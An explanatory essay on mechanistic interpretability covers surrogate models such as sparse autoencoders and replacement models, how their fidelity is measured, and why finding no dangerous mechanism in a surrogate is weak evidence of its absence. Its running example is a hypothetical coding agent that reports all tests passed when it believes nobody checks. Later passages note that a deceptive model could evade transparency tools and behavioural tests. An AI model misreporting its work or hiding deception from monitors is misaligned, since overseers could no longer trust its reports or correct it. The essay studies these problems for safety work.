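# Finding dangerous mechanisms with surrogate models, and why surrogates rarely certify their absence

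## What a surrogate of a neural network is

A surrogate of a neural network is a simpler or more readable model that imitates the network, built so that researchers can study it when the network itself is too complicated to follow. The idea is older than today's language models. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* describes the general method, which is to take a trained model f and train a simpler model M so that M(x) ≈ f(x). For example, a small decision tree can approximate an opaque predictor of diabetes risk. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, mostly build surrogates that imitate the network's internal steps as well as its outputs.

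One reason to want a surrogate is safety. Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a language model that writes software, runs the tests and reports the results. The agent reports failed tests honestly when its instructions contain signs that a person will check the report, and otherwise writes that every test passed. In other words, it misreports its work only when it believes nobody checks, where "believes" is shorthand for an internal state that tracks those signs. Testing the agent from outside may never expose this habit, because a test can easily contain the signs that make the agent honest. Looking inside the agent might reveal it, but the inside is very hard to read. The agent in this example is the original network, meaning the trained model whose safety is in question.

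### Neurons, features and circuits

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. The attention block and the MLP each add their results to the stream. The network's weights are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes as it runs. An MLP is made of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result.

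Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so we can't interpret a network just by matching each neuron to one concept. The leading explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

For example, a network can store two non-negative quantities, a and b, as the single number a − b. A stored 3 then usually means that a is 3 and b is 0, and a stored −2 usually means that b is 2 and a is 0. But if a is 3 and b is 2 at the same time, the stored number is 1 and both readings are wrong. This error is called interference, and it does little harm as long as the two quantities rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as two features stored in one dimension become rarer, a decoder with a simple threshold recovers both almost perfectly,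 while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. When a network stores perhaps millions of concepts in thousands of dimensions this way, individual neurons take part in many concepts at once.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that neurons can come to respond to several concepts even when the network has room for all of them. Whether or not superposition occurs, the single neuron is the wrong unit, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (or a unit in a surrogate) that researchers interpret as representing one concept. Barez and colleagues say that the direction should match the concept and that pushing the activations along it should also change the network's behaviour accordingly.

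A circuit is a map of how features affect one another. Its nodes are features or larger components, and its edges show how information flows between them. The standard example is the induction circuit. Given the sequence A B C A B, many transformers predict C. In a small two-layer network, one attention head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of the first C contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a later head finds that information and copies the C. Researchers have worked out this circuit in detail, but a circuit for the coding agent's false reports would be larger. It might connect a feature for "someone will read this closely" and a feature for "a test failed" to the later parts that determine the report's wording.

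### What the main surrogates take in and return

The most common surrogate is the sparse autoencoder. It takes in the activations at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after the twelfth layer, and returns an approximate copy of them. An encoder E turns the activation vector h into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. A decoder D then adds up one fixed direction for each active feature to produce the copy, D(E(h)). In the basic version, training minimises the squared difference between h and its copy plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values, which keeps most features off for any one input. Researchers can then read a short list of active features, each with a description, instead of thousands of unreadable numbers.

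A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations but not the computation that produced them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists this as one of the method's basic limits, since decomposing a mechanism's inputs and outputs leaves the mechanism itself to be analyzed separately. A transcoder partly addresses this limit. It approximates an MLP's output from the same input, again through a few active features, so it stands in for a piece of computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the circuits, because a concept that persists through ten layers need not appear as ten separate features.

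With a full set of these features, researchers can build a replacement model, which is the original network with every MLP swapped for its reconstruction and the attention blocks left unchanged. Like the original, it takes in a prompt and predicts the next token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built replacement models for a small 18-layer transformer and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using up to 30 million features for Haiku. Roughly a hundred features are active at each token position, and the method uses them to draw a graph of which features drove a given output. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents a software library, tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, that finds such circuits and runs interventions on them, which means changing an internal quantity to see what happens to the output. Training cross-layer transcoders for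 one model of 9 billion parameters takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, according to Barez and colleagues.

Another approach, parameter decomposition, works on a network's weights rather than its activations. It splits the trained weights into simpler components, in the hope that each component does one recognisable job.

Finally, researchers can train a separate network that is easier to read from the start. In distillation, a smaller student network learns to return the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. The student may be as opaque as its teacher, however, and training makes them alike only in their inputs and outputs. A weight-sparse transformer is easier to read. After every training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero, in some cases more than 99% of them, which makes the circuits for particular tasks much smaller.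 According to Barez and colleagues, such networks perform worse at a given size and take far more computation to train, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. A sparse network that learned from text alone also doesn't imitate any particular original, so it is evidence about the coding agent only to the extent that someone has shown the two work alike.

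### The remainder and the error node

One line of algebra covers all these cases:

f(x) = s(x) + e(x)

Here x is an input, f(x) is what the original network computes, s(x) is what the surrogate computes in its place, and e(x) is the part of f(x) that the surrogate does not reproduce. Both functions may stand for the final output or for the activations at some point inside the network. Because e(x) is defined as f(x) − s(x), the equation f(x) = s(x) + e(x) holds for any surrogate, even a worthless one that always returns zero. A surrogate's usefulness depends on how large e(x) is, on which inputs, and what sort of computation it contains.

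A replacement model leaves a remainder at every layer, and each layer passes slightly wrong activations to the next, so the errors can compound. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore repair the surrogate. They run the original network on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors, and hold these fixed in the surrogate. Then they add back the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, as a term called an error node. The repaired surrogate's activations and outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt.

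The repaired model matches the original on the chosen prompt because error nodes add back the differences between the original and the surrogate. Suppose that at one point the original computes 5.0 on that prompt and the surrogate computes 3.8. The error node stores the difference, 1.2, and adding it gives the right value. On another prompt the original might compute 2.0 and the surrogate 2.5. The correction should then be −0.5, so adding the stored 1.2 makes the result less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues compare the repaired model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere, and they state that the repaired model need not use the same mechanisms as the original.

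The error node also leaves its contents unexplained. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, arrows lead out of error nodes but not into them. If the step from "nobody will check" to "leave out the failed tests" lies in the remainder, the coding agent's graph may contain an arrow from an error node to the words "all tests passed" without showing what produced the error. Sharkey and colleagues describe error nodes as containing "everything else" and cite evidence that this is more than noise. A linear formula applied to the original activations predicts much of the error's direction and size, which suggests that sparse dictionaries miss structured parts of what the network represents.

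### How researchers measure fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the original network, and it can be measured in several ways. The most direct is reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the surrogate's version of them. Researchers often divide the average reconstruction error by the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. The result, called the unexplained variance, is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a surrogate that does no better than always returning the mean.

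A small distance can still change the network's predictions a lot, and a large one may barely affect them, so a further test inserts the reconstruction into the running network and measures how much the prediction loss rises. Many papers convert this added loss into a percentage called loss recovery, which compares it with the loss added by removing the activations altogether. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original network, 2.2 with the surrogate inserted and 10.0 with the activations set to zero. The surrogate has then recovered 7.8 of a possible 8.0, or 97.5%. The percentage is so high mostly because the comparison is with a broken network. A stricter measure is the computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 left it predicting text about as well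 as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

The easiest measure to understand is how often the surrogate's output agrees with the original's. The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built for their 18-layer transformer, run without error nodes, picked the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easy cases, so the figure does not estimate agreement on ordinary text. Barez and colleagues add that less strict measures, such as comparing the whole distribution over next tokens, might give a different result.

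These numbers are all averages over a dataset, so they depend on which dataset is used. Ladner and Althoff (2026) observe in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers usually evaluate surrogates on clean data and rarely on inputs altered to cause trouble. Rare inputs also have little effect on an average. If the coding agent's false reports turn up on one prompt in 100,000, a surrogate that gets all of those prompts wrong loses 0.001 percentage points of agreement.

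### Behaviour, mechanism and label

Finding deception inside a model can mean several things, including finding a harmful behaviour or finding a mechanism that causes it. A harmful behaviour is something the network does, such as writing "all tests passed" when three tests failed. A mechanism is the set of internal parts that together cause a kind of behaviour, and it is there whether or not it is active on the inputs tested. A coding agent that misreports only when nobody is checking still has the mechanism for misreporting after a week under observation, even if it has produced no false reports. An agent may also report a failed test as passed because it misread a log file, which doesn't require a mechanism that responds to the absence of a checker.

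A feature's label is a further step removed from the network. Ladner and Althoff describe the usual procedure, in which software gathers the inputs that activate a feature and summarises them in a phrase. The phrase therefore describes when the feature is active, not what it does to the output. For example, a feature labelled "deception" may respond to novels about swindlers and have no effect on any report the agent writes. Shi and colleagues stress that a feature can fit its description well without the network using it. They cite a control experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

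Harmless labels are not reliable evidence of safety either. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that inspects the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious properties, finds none that contributes to deceptive behaviour, and declares the model safer, even though features with harmless labels still influence that behaviour. In the coding agent, those features might be labelled "code review", "end of document" and "summary of results". None of these labels would alarm a reader, and the harm would come from how the features combine.

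An investigator therefore needs to find the mechanism in a surrogate of the coding agent, rather than a suspicious label or a transcript of a lie. The first question is whether the surrogate contains parts that turn the absence of a checker into a false report. The second is what follows about the agent if a careful search of the surrogate finds no such parts.

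## Why showing that a mechanism exists is easier than showing that it does not

Suppose the investigators find a feature in the coding agent's surrogate that is active whenever the prompt contains no sign of a checker, and that pushes the report's wording towards "all tests passed". They can then test the agent itself by running it on a prompt with three failed tests and no sign of a checker, suppressing the corresponding direction in its activations, and seeing whether the report becomes honest. The prompt and the direction together form a witness, which is a specific input and internal mechanism that anyone can re-test in the original network. If the re-test succeeds, the agent has this mechanism even if the surrogate is wrong about nearly everything else.

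When a search of the surrogate finds no dangerous mechanism, the investigators have no prompt to run on the agent and no direction to suppress in it. Any conclusion they draw about the agent therefore depends on how good the surrogate and the search were.

### One witness against every part and every input

Write H(m, x) for "the parts m cause a false report on input x". The claim that the agent has a harmful mechanism is then

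∃m ∃x H(m, x)

which reads "there is a set of parts and an input for which H holds". The claim that it has none is

∀m ∀x ¬H(m, x)

or "for every set of parts and every input, H fails". One true case of H proves the existential claim and refutes the universal one. A case where H fails proves neither, and a million such cases don't either, unless they happen to be all the cases there are.

Showing that something exists is easier than showing that it does not, because a single example is enough. The coelacanth, a fish, disappears from the fossil record in the Cretaceous period, and palaeontologists long believed it extinct. Then, as Brewer recounts in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, somebody caught a live one near the coast of South Africa in 1938.

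Checking every case is infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. The 30 million features in the largest surrogate of Claude 3.5 Haiku also form about 450 trillion pairs, and a mechanism may require more than two features. Absence can be shown when there are few enough cases to check. A network with ten on-off inputs has only 1,024 possible inputs, and a laptop can run them all in a moment. A mathematical proof can also cover an enormous set of inputs at once, but such proofs are very difficult for large networks.

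People who test models from the outside ran into the same asymmetry earlier. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a model's success at a task conclusively shows that it has the capability, while a failure is not strong evidence that it lacks it. In the paper's best example, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of software flaw, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and instructions that surround a model), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The first testers' result was accurate, but it would have been a mistake to treat 5% as the most the model could do.

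### The wish to enumerate every feature

Looking inside a network is appealing partly because it might get around this problem. Researchers can't test every prompt, but they may be able to list every feature in the network.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mostly study superposition in tiny networks, but they also explain why it matters for safety. They wanted confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and they thought that a complete list of features would provide a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". This quantifier is the ∀ in the formula above. In a network without superposition, each neuron represents one feature, so researchers could check every feature by checking every neuron. With superposition, a list of neurons is no longer a list of features, and sparse autoencoders are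 an attempt to recover the list of features after training.

A complete list would have to be very long. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, themselves included, whose names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens. Even a complete list would not be enough. They add in a footnote that a model that represents the world will have to represent bad behaviour too, so "there is no 'deceptive behavior' feature" isn't quite the claim they want to make. The coding agent, for example, needs some concept of a false report to spot one in somebody else's work. A better claim would be that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits, such as those that write the agent's own reports. That is still a universal claim, and it covers the connections between features as well as the features themselves.

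In the informal note *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023), one of the same researchers, states the goal even more plainly. For safety, he wants to be able to say "a model will never lie". He observes that machine learning doesn't normally make such claims, because it measures expected values over a distribution of inputs. The worry is about the worst case and about inputs unlike those in the distribution. His tentative answer is again the complete set of features, which would give researchers something to enumerate over. This would require solving superposition and making the methods work on large models, and Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

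*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means picking a piece of the model and understanding it, such as finding out what one attention head does. Worst-case transparency means answering questions about the entire model, such as whether a given mechanism exists anywhere in it. Hubinger thinks that safety mostly needs worst-case transparency, and that most work up to then had been best-case. Best-case work might reveal deception by luck, if the deception happened to lie in the parts that researchers understood, but it could equally lie in other parts, or in the interactions between parts that researchers understand only individually.

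Even after a successful search, confirming a repair requires showing that a mechanism is absent. If the team finds the agent's false-report mechanism, confirms it, and retrains the agent until it no longer appears, the team must still search the whole agent to show that no such mechanism remains, although one example was enough to show that the agent had one. Hubinger warns that changing the training process may only have made the deception undetectable.

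### From the surrogate to the original network

Researchers who use a surrogate enumerate the parts of one model to make a claim about another. Barez and colleagues, who call a surrogate a "proxy", call the resulting difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms, so a surrogate that matches the original's outputs may lack a mechanism that the original has. Even if the surrogate has no deception circuit, the original may have one. The researchers can conclude only that they did not find the mechanism in the surrogate, which Barez and colleagues consider far from a useful guarantee when the stakes are high.

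A surrogate can match a program's outputs without sharing its mechanism. For example, suppose one program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, keeping a running total, and another computes n(n + 1)/2. They give the same answer for every n, so judged by outputs alone, the formula is a perfect surrogate for the loop. But someone who searched the formula for a running total would find none, and would be wrong to conclude that the loop doesn't keep one.

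Barez and colleagues note that a surrogate may also contain features and circuits that the original lacks, so a positive finding in a surrogate can be wrong about the original, just as a null result can. But researchers can catch a false positive by testing the mechanism against the original, and discard it when it fails. They can't catch a missed mechanism this way, because the surrogate gives them no candidate to test.

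*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a small result that makes the asymmetry exact for one kind of surrogate. Let φ(x) be the network's internal representation of input x, and let p be any instrument that takes this representation and returns a reading. If p(φ(x₁)) ≠ p(φ(x₂)), then φ(x₁) ≠ φ(x₂), because a function can't return two different values for the same argument, so the readings show that the network distinguishes the two inputs. If the readings are equal, the representations may still differ in some respect that p discards, so equal readings show that the network doesn't distinguish the inputs only if p discards no information about the representation.

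Suppose the agent's activations are (4, 1) when the prompt mentions a reviewer and (4, 0) when it doesn't, and a sparse autoencoder copies only the first number. The copy is 4 in both cases, so the agent seems to the researchers to ignore reviewers. But the second number, which the autoencoder left out, shows whether the prompt mentioned one.

This result has two limits. First, it shows only that the agent distinguishes between two prompts. An agent may register that a reviewer exists without ever acting on it, so a difference in readings does not establish a harmful mechanism. Second, the result applies only to surrogates that read the agent's own activations. A distilled student computes its own activations from the prompt, so if they differ between two prompts, the student distinguishes the prompts, but the agent might not.

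Barez and colleagues imagine an analysis that finds no deception circuit after examining 30% of a network's computation, and point out that the circuit may be in the other 70%. Such an analysis would have a 30% chance of finding the circuit only if harmful mechanisms were equally likely to lie anywhere in the computation, and nobody has shown this. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report what fraction they examined and with which tools, and limit their claims to that fraction and those tools.

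An explanation that looks complete may not be. Barez and colleagues describe one such case. In 2023, researchers proposed an account of the algorithm that networks learn when trained on group operations (rules for combining elements, such as adding hours on a clock). Another team argued in 2024 that the account was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. If researchers had to revise their explanation of how networks perform such a narrow task twice, a claim to have listed everything inside a commercial coding agent deserves considerable suspicion.

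### Bayes' rule for a finding and for a null result

None of this makes a null result worthless, and the question is how much it is worth. Three numbers decide it. Let p be the prior, the probability before the search that the original network has the mechanism. Let s be the search's sensitivity, the probability that it reports a mechanism when one is present. Let f be its false-positive rate, the probability that it reports one when none is present. Bayes' rule then gives

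P(present | finding) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

P(present | null result) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the prior is 10%, the search's sensitivity is 40% and its false-positive rate is 5%. These values are invented, and measured sensitivities vary a lot with the method and the mechanism. Of a thousand networks, 100 have the mechanism, and the search flags 40 of them. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 clean networks. So 40 of the 85 flagged networks have the mechanism, and a finding raises the probability from 10% to about 47%. Of the 915 networks the search doesn't flag, 60 have the mechanism, so a null result lowers the probability from 10% to about 6.6%.

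A finding is hardly conclusive at this point, but the investigators can re-test each of the 85 findings in the original network. Suppose the re-test cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% and loses no true findings. That leaves the 40 real cases and about one false positive, so the probability that the mechanism is present after a finding rises to about 98%. Nobody re-tests the 60 networks that the search missed, because it never flagged them, so the probability that the mechanism is present after a null result only falls from 6.6% to 6.3%.

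Reducing that figure to 0.1% would require a sensitivity of about 99.1%. The search would have to miss fewer than 1 in 100 of the networks that have the mechanism, down from 60 in 100.

| Prior | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Probability after a finding | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 47% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 40% | 0.1% | 98% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
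| 10% | 99.1% | 5% | 69% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 40% | 5% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.1% | 80% | 0.6% |

A finding multiplies the odds that the mechanism is present by s/f. With the numbers above, this factor is 8 before the re-test and 400 after it, and it has no upper limit, because f can keep shrinking towards zero even if s stays at only 40%. A null result multiplies the odds by (1 − s)/(1 − f), which is never smaller than 1 − s, so with a sensitivity of 40% it can't go below 0.6, however careful the investigators are about false alarms. They can strengthen a finding by examining one candidate more closely, but to strengthen a null result they need to get better at finding things they have been missing, without knowing what those things are.

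### When a null result is strong and a finding is weak

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally, as Stephens (2011) shows with a short proof in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. If people are more likely to find bear tracks around a cabin when a bear has visited than when none has, they are more likely to find no tracks when no bear has visited than when one has. Looking and finding no tracks therefore lowers the probability that a bear visited. In the terms used here, whenever s is greater than f, 1 − s is less than 1 − f, so a null result counts against the mechanism. The proof requires that somebody actually looked, that they weren't already certain, and that they took account of everything they knew. It does not establish how much the probability should fall, as Stephens acknowledges.

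The strength of a null result depends on how surprising it would be for the search to miss something that was there. Brewer gives the name Probabilistic View to the position that absence of evidence is strong evidence of absence only when the evidence was highly expected. In 1895 a colleague credited the geologist Dugald Bell with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, yet Bell argued from absence two years later. He reasoned that if the sea had once covered the land in dispute, it would have left traces in countless places, and geologists had found hardly any that couldn't be put down to other causes. The search was very likely to find such traces if they existed, so the null result was strong evidence. A null result from searching a surrogate could be strong in the same way if the search reliably found mechanisms of the kind in question.

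It is hard to know a search's sensitivity, meaning how likely it is to find a mechanism that is present. Geologists have the same problem in dating the start of plate tectonics. Certain rocks that many of them think form only where plates meet are almost entirely missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Brewer reports geologist Robert Stern's argument that this is a true absence and not a result of erosion, because other traces of plate tectonics survive from 1.8 to 2 billion years ago, so rocks from the period in between should have survived too. An opponent can reply that something peculiar to that period destroyed them. Researchers who estimate a search's sensitivity by planting known mechanisms in a network are open to a similar reply, since the mechanism they fear may be harder to find than the ones they planted. A low false-positive rate doesn't establish sensitivity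 either. Stephens points out that in drug trials, nobody can calculate a test's power to detect a real effect from its significance level alone.

Brewer thinks the Probabilistic View is incomplete. Geologists sometimes have good reason to treat absence as evidence even when they were unlikely to find anything, because doing so gives them a starting point for further questions, such as whether erosion destroys all rocks at the same rate. He calls this the Pragmatic View. Interpretability researchers could sensibly do the same by provisionally assuming that the agent lacks the mechanism, then asking what would have to be true of the surrogate for that assumption to be right. But this doesn't lower the probability that the mechanism is there, and a company deciding whether to release the agent needs to know that probability.

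A null result can also be worthless. Stephens imagines sharing the cabin with a friend who covers up any bear tracks. Clean snow is then equally likely whether or not a bear has been by, so the sensitivity equals the false-positive rate and the odds don't change. A network can also hide the evidence. Mahran proves that a model able to draw every distinction that a weaker model draws could in principle imitate the weaker model exactly, and that no behavioural test would then tell the two apart. That proof doesn't cover inspecting a model's internals, but Hubinger suggests that a deceptive model that knew about transparency tools could adopt a policy as simple as not thinking about deception very often.

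A finding can also be weak evidence. With a prior of 1%, 10 in 1,000 networks have the mechanism. The search in the example flags 4 of these and about 50 of the others, so a flagged network has only about a 7% chance of having the mechanism. Confirming the finding in the original network raises this to 80%. Searches through many candidates are particularly prone to false alarms. If each of 1,000 harmless features has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking harmful by accident, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%. Until somebody re-tests it, an alarming feature in a surrogate is only a candidate for a witness, and it may be weaker evidence than a null result from a very sensitive search.

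### Several null results with a shared blind spot

A team that can't build one search with 99% sensitivity might hope to reach that level by combining several weaker ones. Suppose ten searches each have a sensitivity of 40%, and a re-test in the original network removes practically all false alarms. If the searches fail independently, the chance that all ten miss a mechanism is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Ten null results would then lower a prior of 10% to about 0.07%, which is lower than a null result from the single search with 99.1% sensitivity would bring it.

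Now suppose that all ten searches use the same surrogate, and that half of the mechanisms the team fears would fall in its remainder. Each search finds 80% of the mechanisms that the surrogate reproduces and none of the others. Its sensitivity is still 40%, so one null result still lowers the probability to about 6.3%. But ten null results lower it only to about 5.3%, and a thousand would do no better. Ten searches are enough to almost rule out a mechanism in the surrogate, but no number of them can detect the half that the surrogate leaves out. A single perfect search of the same surrogate would also lower the probability only to about 5.3%.

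The team can't tell which of these situations it is in from the measured sensitivity of each search alone. It also needs to know whether the searches miss the same mechanisms. Mahran gives a criterion for the related case of monitors that distinguish between inputs: an additional monitor adds something if, and only if, it separates a pair of inputs that the existing monitors together do not. By this standard, running a second labelling program over the same sparse autoencoder adds little, since it starts from the same incomplete copy of the activations. A classifier trained directly on the agent's activations might add more, because it can use information the autoencoder discards, to the extent that the agent can't shape those activations to mislead it. Barez and colleagues likewise want mechanistic analysis backed by behavioural and adversarial tests, and by formal verification where possible.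 But different methods can still miss the same behaviour. For example, if the agent reports honestly whenever a prompt resembles a test, a behavioural test and a surrogate trained only on test-like prompts may both miss the same false reports.

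## How a mechanism can be missing from a surrogate with high fidelity

A surrogate can score well on the common measures of fidelity and still lack the mechanism behind the coding agent's false reports. This can happen in several ways. A larger dictionary (the set of features available to the surrogate) would help with some, but others would remain at any dictionary size.

### Rare behaviour barely changes an average

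Researchers often compare a surrogate's predictions with the original network's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one input, this is Σ p log(p/q), summed over all possible next tokens, where p is the probability the original gives a token and q is the probability the surrogate gives it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 0 means the predictions are identical. A divergence of 10 nats could mean that the original gives a token a probability close to 1 and the surrogate gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

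Suppose the average divergence is 0.01 nats, and the original has a mechanism that is active on one input in a million and shifts the output by 10 nats. If the surrogate lacks this mechanism, the omission contributes 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001 nats, or 0.1% of the average. A surrogate that copied the mechanism and was otherwise the same would score 0.00999 nats. An average of 0.01 nats is compatible with errors of 10 nats on as many as one input in a thousand.

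This assumes that the test data contain the mechanism at its true rate, and a small test probably won't contain it. A random sample of a million inputs has a 37% chance of including no case of a one-in-a-million behaviour, and it takes about three million inputs to reduce that chance to 5%. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which compares ways of training cross-layer transcoders, scores their attribution graphs (graphs of which features drove an output) on 100 prompts. That is a substantial test for this method, because each prompt requires a full run of the replacement model and a calculation for every active feature at every token. But the chance that 100 random prompts include a one-in-a-million case is 1 in 10,000.

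Rarity also makes a mechanism harder for the surrogate to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) analyzes this effect for a feature that is active with probability ρ and doesn't interact with others. Averaged over inputs, the training signal that corrects the feature's direction is proportional to ρ. For the same error, a feature active once in a million inputs therefore gets a correction 10,000 times smaller than one active once in a hundred. The paper proposes a training method that rescales the corrections to cancel this factor. That should help with features that are rare in the training data, but no rescaling can help with a feature that never occurs there.

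### Too few features for every concept

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known measurement of what a dictionary leaves out. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest had about 34 million features, of which roughly 12 million were live, meaning active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

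They then took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared how often each concept's name appeared in text with whether the dictionary had a feature for it. A concept was more likely than not to have a feature once its frequency exceeded a threshold slightly below one over the number of live features. For 12 million live features, that is about one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live features. If learning a concept takes a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow in proportion too.

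The rule is based on concepts with one-word names, and nobody has shown that it holds for something as abstract as "nobody will check this report". Templeton and colleagues also could not tell whether a concept lacked a feature because it was rare in Claude's training text or because it was rare in the autoencoders', since the two closely resembled each other.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found the same effect of rarity with photographs of birds. The concept "purple underparts" appeared in so few images that the autoencoder learned no dedicated feature for it. None of the four images retrieved for the best-matching feature showed a bird with purple underparts.

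A dictionary can also miss most of the features even when it is large enough to hold them all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial activations whose true features were known. The activations had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each autoencoder had a dictionary of exactly 3,200 features. When all the true features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of them, while the fourth recovered nearly all. When some features were rarer than others, all four designs captured only the most frequent ones. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly concludes, from theory and experiment, that these methods generally fail to recover every feature unless the true features are extremely sparse.

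Templeton and colleagues changed the values of some of the features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's behaviour changed accordingly. The fact that the dictionary explained a similar share of the variance (at least 65%) therefore doesn't show that its features are illusory. But explained variance alone doesn't establish how many of the original model's features a dictionary contains, and a better score can even come from the wrong features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that one type of autoencoder with a more flexible encoder improved its reconstructions by exploiting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the true ones.

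### Behaviour that the training data do not contain

A sparse dictionary learns only features that are active somewhere in its training data. The features that would worry a safety team most, such as one for the intention to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in ordinary use. If they were often active, somebody would probably have noticed the behaviour and withdrawn the model. A safety argument based on monitoring them would also require them to stay inactive. So the more dangerous and better hidden a mechanism is, the less likely a surrogate trained on ordinary text is to capture it.

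The team can look for activity outside ordinary use, but then it has to assume that what it learns there carries over. It could record the coding agent's activations while the agent reads transcripts in which another program falsifies test results. But the feature that is active when the agent reads about a false report may not be the one that is active when it writes its own. The team could also instruct the agent to lie, but the agent may use different parts when it lies on instruction than when it lies unprompted, and if it has been trained well enough, it may refuse. If the team instead trains the dictionary on a version of the agent from before its safety training, it has to assume that the features survived that training.

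Features that are also active in harmless behavior are easier to study. An agent may lie harmlessly when it plays a party game or writes dialogue for a crooked salesman. If it uses the same feature to lie about test results, a dictionary trained on games and dialogue could include that feature. The team would have to test whether the feature is the same.

Measuring fidelity on fresh data doesn't reveal this kind of gap if they come from the same source as the original data. A surrogate could have no error on ordinary coding tasks and still compute something quite different from the agent on other kinds of tasks.

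In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) use a form of parameter decomposition to extract only the parts of a small transformer that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. Mechanisms that are never active on CSS go into a catch-all component, which the method doesn't break down further. Run on their own, the 1,638 extracted components have an average divergence from the original model of about 0.6 on CSS, but at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text, they tend to predict "the" repeatedly. A score measured only on CSS would not reveal this failure. Vigouroux and Sharkey chose what to leave out, but a team that trains a surrogate on general text may not know what is missing from it.

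### Structure in the remainder

The remaining error, which Engels, Smith and Tegmark call dark matter, is more than noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), they measured how much of it is predictable in three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the autoencoder, a linear formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size and 15% to 72% (typically about half) of the error vector itself.

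Larger autoencoders also had the most trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones, so if a team repeats its search with a bigger dictionary and again finds nothing, the second result isn't independent of the first. A different kind of surrogate may share this weakness. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces a sparse replacement for attention layers and reports that, across about 10,000 tokens, the sizes of its errors were correlated with the sizes of the errors made by sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers. The paper suggests that very rare features may be part of the reason, or that the original model represents some things in a way that no sparse dictionary captures well.

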